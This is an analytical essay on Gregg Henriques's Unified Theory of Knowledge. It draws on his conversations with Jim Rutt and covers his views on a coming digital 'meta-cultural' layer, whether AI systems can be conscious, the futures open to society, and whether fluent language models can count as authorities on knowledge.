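The most probing public discussion of the book is *EP 273 Gregg Henriques on the Unified Theory of Knowledge*, a podcast episode that Jim Rutt released on December 3, 2024. Rutt has long been associated with the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Henriques had mailed the institute his Tree of Knowledge in 2001, and he joked on the show that he was one of the cranks who send it theories. Rutt replied that nobody there at the time could have judged his theory.

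Rutt accepted the Tree of Knowledge as roughly correct and called the account of mindedness Henriques's biggest contribution. But he thought it centered too much on humans. Octopuses and vertebrates probably developed conscious experience separately, so he doubted that one label, Mind 2, should cover both. Henriques answered that the label refers to having a subjective point of view, however it evolved. This is a good answer because biologists use "wing" for both birds and bats, even though their wings evolved separately.

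Henriques did less well on the coin. Rutt said that the mathematical statements were true but that he saw only a distant metaphorical connection between them and the rest of the idea. Henriques did not answer this objection. He said that the full explanation would take too long, mentioned a link to quantum mechanics, and promised to explain the underlying logic another day.

However, imaginary numbers are imaginary only in name. Engineers use them to calculate alternating currents, which are physically real. Quantum physicists use them too, but this does not connect the numbers to anyone's point of view. For the mathematics to add anything, Henriques would have to say what in a person's experience corresponds to a position on the circle, and what new conclusions follow. His point about the missing individual does not depend on the mathematics and would be easier to accept without it.

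Rutt and Henriques disagreed mostly about what the word "metaphysics" means. Rutt used it for claims about things that science could never investigate, and he rejected such claims. Henriques said that this describes the supernatural, which he also rejects. He uses "metaphysics" to mean a set of carefully defined basic concepts, such as mind and behavior, that scientists need before they can interpret their findings. He was happy for Rutt to call it a descriptive system instead, and Rutt seemed content with that. Henriques's answer meets the objection, but it leaves open whether he has chosen the best definitions.

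Rutt disliked the talk of God even more, and compared the concept to Santa Claus. Henriques replied that ideas of God have shaped history far more than Santa Claus has, and that he believes in the concept of God, not in a being who listens to conversations. His elephant sun god combines the Egyptian god Ra, the Hindu god Ganesha and the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. It stands for truth, goodness and beauty, and he hopes it will help him talk with religious people.

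This clears him of the charge of believing in the supernatural, but it does not show that the system needs a god. By the end, Henriques had accepted that Rutt could share the values and ignore the garden. Henriques is also partly responsible for the misunderstanding. According to Rowson, the book's back cover has the mantra "Marry the Coin to the Tree in the Garden under God".

Henriques assured Rutt that nothing in UTOK breaks the causal closure of physics, the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. At the conference four months later, Vervaeke told the other speakers that they were in effect talking about God, though the word made him uneasy, and that abstract entities have a causal reality of their own. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and Henriques and Vervaeke will need to explain in their joint book how they fit together.

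Rowson, who co-founded an organization with similar interests, admires the work that went into UTOK but reacts badly to it, and admits that envy may be part of the reason. He thinks people should absorb many maps of this kind and then respond freely to what is in front of them, and worries that anyone who lives with one map for too long will get lost inside it. He doesn't identify any errors in UTOK or anyone it has misled. Still, a newcomer has to learn eight ideas, a coin, two bees, a dragon and a god before using the whole system, and some people who would find the Tree of Knowledge helpful will probably give up before they reach it.

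## How he came to write about artificial intelligence

Rutt disliked the garden and its god, but he thought another idea in the 2024 book was enormous. This idea was the fifth joint point, where digital systems and human culture would form a new layer above the existing four. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that if the idea is right, the present is comparable to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared about 530 million years ago. Most of what Henriques says about artificial intelligence depends on this idea, which he published long before ChatGPT.

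### The argument

Henriques reaches the fifth joint point in three steps:

1. Each layer above matter arose with a new system for processing information and a network for sharing it. These were genes for life, nervous systems for mind and language for culture.
2. In the twentieth century, people built computers and connected them through the internet. Together with AI, these form another such system.
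3. A new layer may therefore be forming in the twenty-first century.

He first called the new layer "meta-culture", because it would stand above culture as culture stands above mind. He now also calls it the digital meta-cultural dimension. In his view, most older technology is not part of this layer, because it stayed separate from the way people process information. That separation began to narrow with writing and money, and narrowed much further with computers, which process information themselves and return results that affect what people do next.

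In an earlier episode of The Jim Rutt Show, from about 2020, Henriques said he saw where the pattern led six weeks to six months after sketching the Tree of Knowledge in 1997. That date relies on his recollection. The idea appeared in print at least as early as his 2011 book, eleven years before ChatGPT.

Rutt read aloud two passages from the book's ninth chapter. One is about whether population growth, depleted resources and groups clinging to their own versions of the truth will end in global conflict. In the other, humanity's purpose is to build a global system of justification that joins wisdom to science and technology. Neither mentions AI, but in the conversation Henriques named it, along with globalization and digital communication, as something the old institutions would be unable to handle.

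### Game B

The academic critics of Henriques's theory had argued with him about psychology rather than the future. He found people who shared his interest in the future after the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson became famous in 2016. The controversy around Peterson drew Henriques toward online groups that thought society needed new ways of making sense of the world.

One of these groups was Game B, which grew out of meetings in Staunton, Virginia, in 2013. Its founders, including Rutt and the technology entrepreneur Jordan Hall, wanted to design a more cooperative social order. They called the existing one, in which people compete for status and resources, "Game A". Staunton is a short drive from James Madison University, but Henriques did not hear about the meetings until years later.

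When he and Rutt compared their ideas in about 2020, Rutt said that "meta-culture" meant almost exactly the same thing as his own phrase "what comes next". Henriques recognized his own worry about outdated institutions in Hall's term "Blue Church". They found the overlap encouraging because they had started from different places. But they also agreed that neither could say exactly what was coming, and this vagueness made it easier for their forecasts to agree.

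Hall came on Henriques's podcast, UTOKing with Gregg, on September 8, 2021. The notes to *Ep 26* (2021) list AI among Hall's interests, but the conversation was mainly about how people could consciously evolve into a new way of living, with paragliding as the metaphor. Chatbots then gave Henriques a concrete example, and by December 2024 he was describing large language models as part of the transition.

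### Jellyfish and crabs

Henriques thinks humanity is at the stage of the jellyfish, which has no brain but can swim and catch food using a net of nerve cells spread through its body. Other animals later concentrated their nerve cells into brains, and he points to crabs as an example of the more sophisticated behavior that followed. The internet has connected people and computers in a loose net, and he expects it to consolidate as people work with language models and their successors.

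The result might be what he calls "natural artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Henriques adds "natural" to mean a fusion of human and machine intelligence. He asked on the show whether this was coming and then talked about what would happen when it did, so he seems to expect it. He did not say whether the fusion would require brain implants or whether people working closely with chatbots would be enough, in which case it has already begun.

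One weakness in the comparison is that the companies, governments and individuals on the internet lack the common interest that a crab's cells have. Those cells carry the same genes and die together if the crab dies, so natural selection favored cells that worked for the whole animal. If the network consolidates, it may do so under whoever owns the largest AI systems. But a net doesn't have to consolidate, since jellyfish still thrive without brains.

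### Would four transitions predict a fifth?

Rutt did not challenge Henriques's inference from past layers to a new one, and said he had a strong intuition that it was correct. Henriques's examples suggest that a new layer needs a new information system, but his prediction requires that a new information system will produce a new layer. Neither man proposed testing this, and it does not always happen. The immune system stores information about past infections and its cells signal to one another, but it is not a layer in the Tree of Knowledge. Writing let people store and share information in ways that speech could not, but Henriques treats it as part of culture, not as a separate layer.

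He could answer that a layer also needs a new kind of actor. In his article *Understanding Consciousness*, Henriques pairs genes with cells, networks of neurons with animals, and propositions with persons. Digital systems would need a matching actor. His fusion of human and machine intelligence might be one, but he has not described it well enough for anyone to recognize it.

The number of past transitions is also a matter of choice. Henriques, Michalski and colleagues (2019) set their four joint points beside the eight thresholds of Big History, and Harold Morowitz, who introduced Rutt to the study of complexity, counted 28 stages of emergence. Someone who starts from 28 would not be surprised by another, but would have less reason to expect it to transform civilization. None of these lists gives a date for the next transition. Life began about 4 billion years ago, animals with brains appeared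 more than 500 million years ago, and culture in Henriques's sense took off in the last 50,000 years. Henriques places the next step in this century because of what computers can do, not because of the intervals between earlier steps.

Language models are an awkward example of a new information system because, like the printing press, they work in language, which already belongs to culture. But unlike a press, which only copies what a person has written, they compose their own sentences and can reason with them, which until recently only people could do. This ability is a better argument for the fifth joint point than the pattern of past layers, and it doesn't depend on the Tree of Knowledge.

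The prediction is hard to test. Henriques told Rutt that everything feels unsettled because the world is still in the middle of the transition, and that life might become predictable again once the new layer stabilizes. Both continued upheaval and calm would therefore fit his account. To make it testable, he would have to say in advance what digital systems must do to count as a layer. He could require, for example, that they maintain themselves and pursue aims that no person gave them. If AI systems became far more capable over the next few decades but still did only what people asked, that would be evidence that they had remained part of culture.

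### AI without a mind

Henriques's fullest statement on AI minds is *Understanding Consciousness*. It first appeared on Medium, and UX Magazine's *Gregg Henriques* lists it under 2025. He wrote it in response to a public discussion in which the physicist Brian Greene asked two guests whether AI could be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers thought a conscious silicon machine was quite possible in the future. The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more doubtful because he suspected that consciousness might depend on biology. He also warned that people readily credit language models with understanding because the models talk.

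Henriques thinks the discussion suffered because the speakers used one word for three things. His answer is different for each of them.

| Sense of "consciousness" | What it covers | Does current AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness 1 | Being aware of surroundings and responding to them | Yes, in an artificial form |
| Consciousness 2 | Subjective experience | No |
| Consciousness 3 | Explicit awareness of oneself, usually in words | Some aspects, in some language models |

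The three senses parallel his three kinds of mindedness, except that he defines consciousness by what it does, so a machine could in principle have it. He defines mindedness as belonging to animals with brains and complex active bodies, and therefore concludes that AI systems "are not and cannot be minded".

This follows from the definition alone and does not rule out machines that feel. Henriques shows this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Susan Schneider, in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with silicon chips. He doubts that anyone could do this. But if it worked and the person were still there afterward, he would say that they had kept their consciousness and lost their mindedness in the structural sense. The question of whether an AI system can suffer is therefore about consciousness rather than mindedness.

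Henriques writes at one point that AI systems clearly do not have subjective experience, and at another that there is no evidence that they do. The second claim is easier to defend, because he also says that nobody can observe another being's experience directly. With people, the main evidence is what they report about themselves. But if language models can talk about themselves without having any experience, as he believes, their reports cannot settle the question. He would need some other test, and his emphasis on brains and bodies suggests he would look for one there, but he does not provide it.

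In the conversation with Rutt in about 2020, Henriques had been more open to the possibility that future machines would be conscious. Rutt had written a program that simulated a white-tailed deer, with modules for attention and several kinds of memory, and he considered it conscious in a very minimal way. Henriques replied that it probably simulated an animal's awareness and responses, but he doubted that there was anything it was like to be the deer. Rutt accepted that nothing he had built in was likely to produce experience, but said he would not be shocked if machines had it in a hundred years. Henriques said he basically agreed. This is consistent with the later article, whose firm denial applies to the systems that exist now.

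### Three futures

Henriques compares humanity to a biplane flying into a hurricane, whose pilot needs accurate instruments. In the 2024 conversation with Rutt, he described three possible outcomes. In the first, digital change causes so much disorder that societies collapse. In the second, governments try to contain the disorder and create a totalitarian state like the one in George Orwell's *1984*. The third is a wiser order in which people use the new technology to live by their values. He calls this the "third attractor", an attractor being a state that a system tends to settle into.

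Rutt said the term was a simplification of his own essay on a "fifth attractor". He lists four bad outcomes: rule by technology owners, rule by religious authorities, a new fascism, and chaos. He said that the number is arbitrary, but that there are far more ways for a society to go wrong than to go right, and that people should not embrace a new order merely because it is different. Rutt's version improves on Henriques's, in which the good future lies between too much order and too little, because a society could avoid both extremes and still be unjust. Henriques seemed to accept the correction, and was soon talking about the fifth attractor himself.

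In the earlier conversation, he had said more about what would make an order wise, proposing three values that people everywhere might share: dignity, well-being and integrity. He took dignity from the United Nations' declaration of human rights and well-being from the World Health Organization's mission. By integrity he means honesty and soundness. As evidence that such values are universal, he pointed out that nobody, not even Hitler, justifies himself by announcing that his claims are false and will make his listeners' lives worse. But this shows only that people everywhere want to seem truthful and good. They can still disagree about what is good, and a government that monitors everyone's messages could say it was protecting their well-being.

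### What schools should do

Henriques explains the current confusion by comparing it to evolution, which needs variation, selection and retention. The internet produces an enormous variety of claims, but society has not found good ways to select the ones worth keeping. Rutt added that language models make the problem much worse, because anyone can now use one to create a convincing website for a made-up newspaper.

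Rutt's remedy is a personal AI agent that filters out worthless material but lets through some of the best arguments against its owner's views. Henriques liked the idea and linked it to the iQuad Coin, since such an agent would need a model of its owner's particular outlook. His own remedy is for schools to teach people to recognize nonsense and avoid spreading it, and to give them a framework, such as UTOK, into which they can fit new information.

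Education is a slow remedy for the problem he describes. He thinks the next couple of decades will be critical, but a child who starts kindergarten now will need 13 years to finish high school, and someone would first have to write the curriculum and train the teachers. Education also has little effect on the people who decide how AI is built. When Rutt complained that Congress knew nothing about the risks of AGI and said society probably needed entirely new institutions, Henriques went back to talking about education.

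In these conversations and the article on consciousness, he takes no position on how governments should regulate AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He also takes no position on therapy chatbots, although they are the use of AI closest to his profession.

### Knowledge and machine-checked proof

In June 2025, John Nosta declared in Psychology Today that knowledge is dead. He meant the fixed, objective Knowledge, with a capital K, that people used to find in books and institutions and that gave those institutions their authority. He thinks facts themselves are more abundant than ever. Henriques replied on the same site with "Knowledge Is Dead!? Long Live Knowledge!", in which he argues that producing meaningful language does not make an AI model an authority on what is known.

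His other statements support this conclusion. Justification systems theory holds that people question a statement to find out whether it is justified. In *Understanding Consciousness*, he adds that hardly anyone does all the checking alone. Most people who accept the Standard Model, the physicists' theory of elementary particles, cannot verify its equations and trust physicists to have done so. If the physicists are wrong or dishonest, everyone who relies on them is misled. On this view, a claim becomes shared knowledge when some people have examined the reasons for it and others have grounds to trust those people. A language model can produce the claim, but its fluency does not give people grounds to trust it.

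Mathematical proof is a good test of this view. Suppose an AI system proves a famous conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the proof runs to several million lines.

If Henriques means that people should not accept a claim merely because a model produced it, such a proof would support his view. Mathematicians would not have to trust the model, because the checking program applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run it again. This is the kind of public justification his theory requires, and it depends less on trust in experts than most people's acceptance of the Standard Model does.

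If he means that only people can justify a claim, the proof would be evidence against his view. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than eleven days for every million lines. Machines would do the detailed checking, and people would have smaller jobs, such as confirming that the statement in Lean matched the conjecture.

However, people who question a claim usually want to know why it is true as well as whether it is. A proof of that length would show a human reader only that the conjecture is true. To learn why, mathematicians would still need a version short and clear enough to study.

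Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. No program can do the same for a chatbot's opinion about why a marriage failed or whether a patient is likely to attempt suicide. Henriques's warning about fluent language matters much more in such cases, because a wrong answer can sound as convincing as a right one and someone may act on it before anyone checks it.
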